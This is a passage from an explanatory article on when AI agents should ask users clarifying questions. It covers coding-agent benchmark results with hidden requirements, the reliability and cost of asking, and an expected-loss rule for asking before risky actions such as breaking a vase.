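| Answers before and during coding | 26 | 13 |
| All requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

The scores without questions probably make the agents' guesses look worse than they were. The tests only work if the program starts in a particular way and its output has a particular format, so they would fail software a real client could have used after a small change. But this can't explain the gap between the second row and the last, because the agents had instructions to ask about those details. Across the nine models, the typical conversation ended with only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements fully disclosed.

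Surprisingly, both models did much worse when they could also ask questions during coding. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers, and they found that these agents also understood the requirements less well at the end. For now, it may be better to settle the goal before starting, but real clients don't always make that possible. In the conversations behind these tasks, an average of 31% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged only after the first quarter of the conversation.

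Running an agent cost between $0.10 and $11.03 per task, including the coding. That is small compared with what the clients had paid, so the main drawback of asking is probably the time it takes the client, which the study didn't measure.

Answers can also be wrong. A second program checked the simulated client's replies before the agent received them. About 7% of the client's first replies were both wrong and sent back for revision, even though it had the complete requirements. A person who is busy or undecided may well do worse, and KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person never answers wrongly.

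These tests also make it easier than usual to notice that something is missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally vague reports contain more concrete detail than the ones they shortened, and they gave their agents clear instructions about asking questions. *AM-Bench* (2026) likewise uses a language model to remove details from existing tasks. *AmbiBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, instead grades instructions on four levels from detailed to ambiguous. When a user asks for a cup on the shelf, the request sounds complete, so nothing appears to be missing.

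### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose an agent's best guess is wrong with probability p, a wrong guess causes the user a loss L, and answering a question takes time and attention worth c to them. If the answer is reliable, the agent should ask when p × L is greater than c. KnowNo and the entropy threshold account for p but not L.

In the next table, a question costs the user 1 point, and KnowNo keeps options with a probability of at least 0.20, as before.

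| Decision | Chance the guess is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected loss | Worth asking? | Does KnowNo ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side of the bowl to put a block on | 45% | 1 | 0.45 | No | Yes |
| Whether the user means the metal bowl or the plastic one for the microwave | 5% | 100 | 5 | Yes | No |

KnowNo asks about the blocks when it should ask about the bowls instead. Choosing a lower error rate would eventually make it ask about the bowls, but it would also ask about many more blocks. A designer could calibrate dangerous tasks separately or multiply each probability by an estimate of the harm. Both methods require some idea of what the user would mind, which the question was supposed to find out. But a rough idea is enough, because an agent can tell that it should ask before breaking a vase without knowing whether the vase is worth 30 points or 300.

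To ask about the vase, the robot has to predict that its plan would break it. As it moves a cup from a drawer to a shelf, it could then ask whether the user would rather wait seven more steps and keep the vase, and the answer would be worth 33 points. But a planner that describes every outcome as "cup on the shelf" can't distinguish outcomes where the vase breaks from those where it doesn't, so it has no reason to ask about the vase. Even if it asks which shelf the user means and gets a clear and truthful answer, it might still knock the vase over on the way there.
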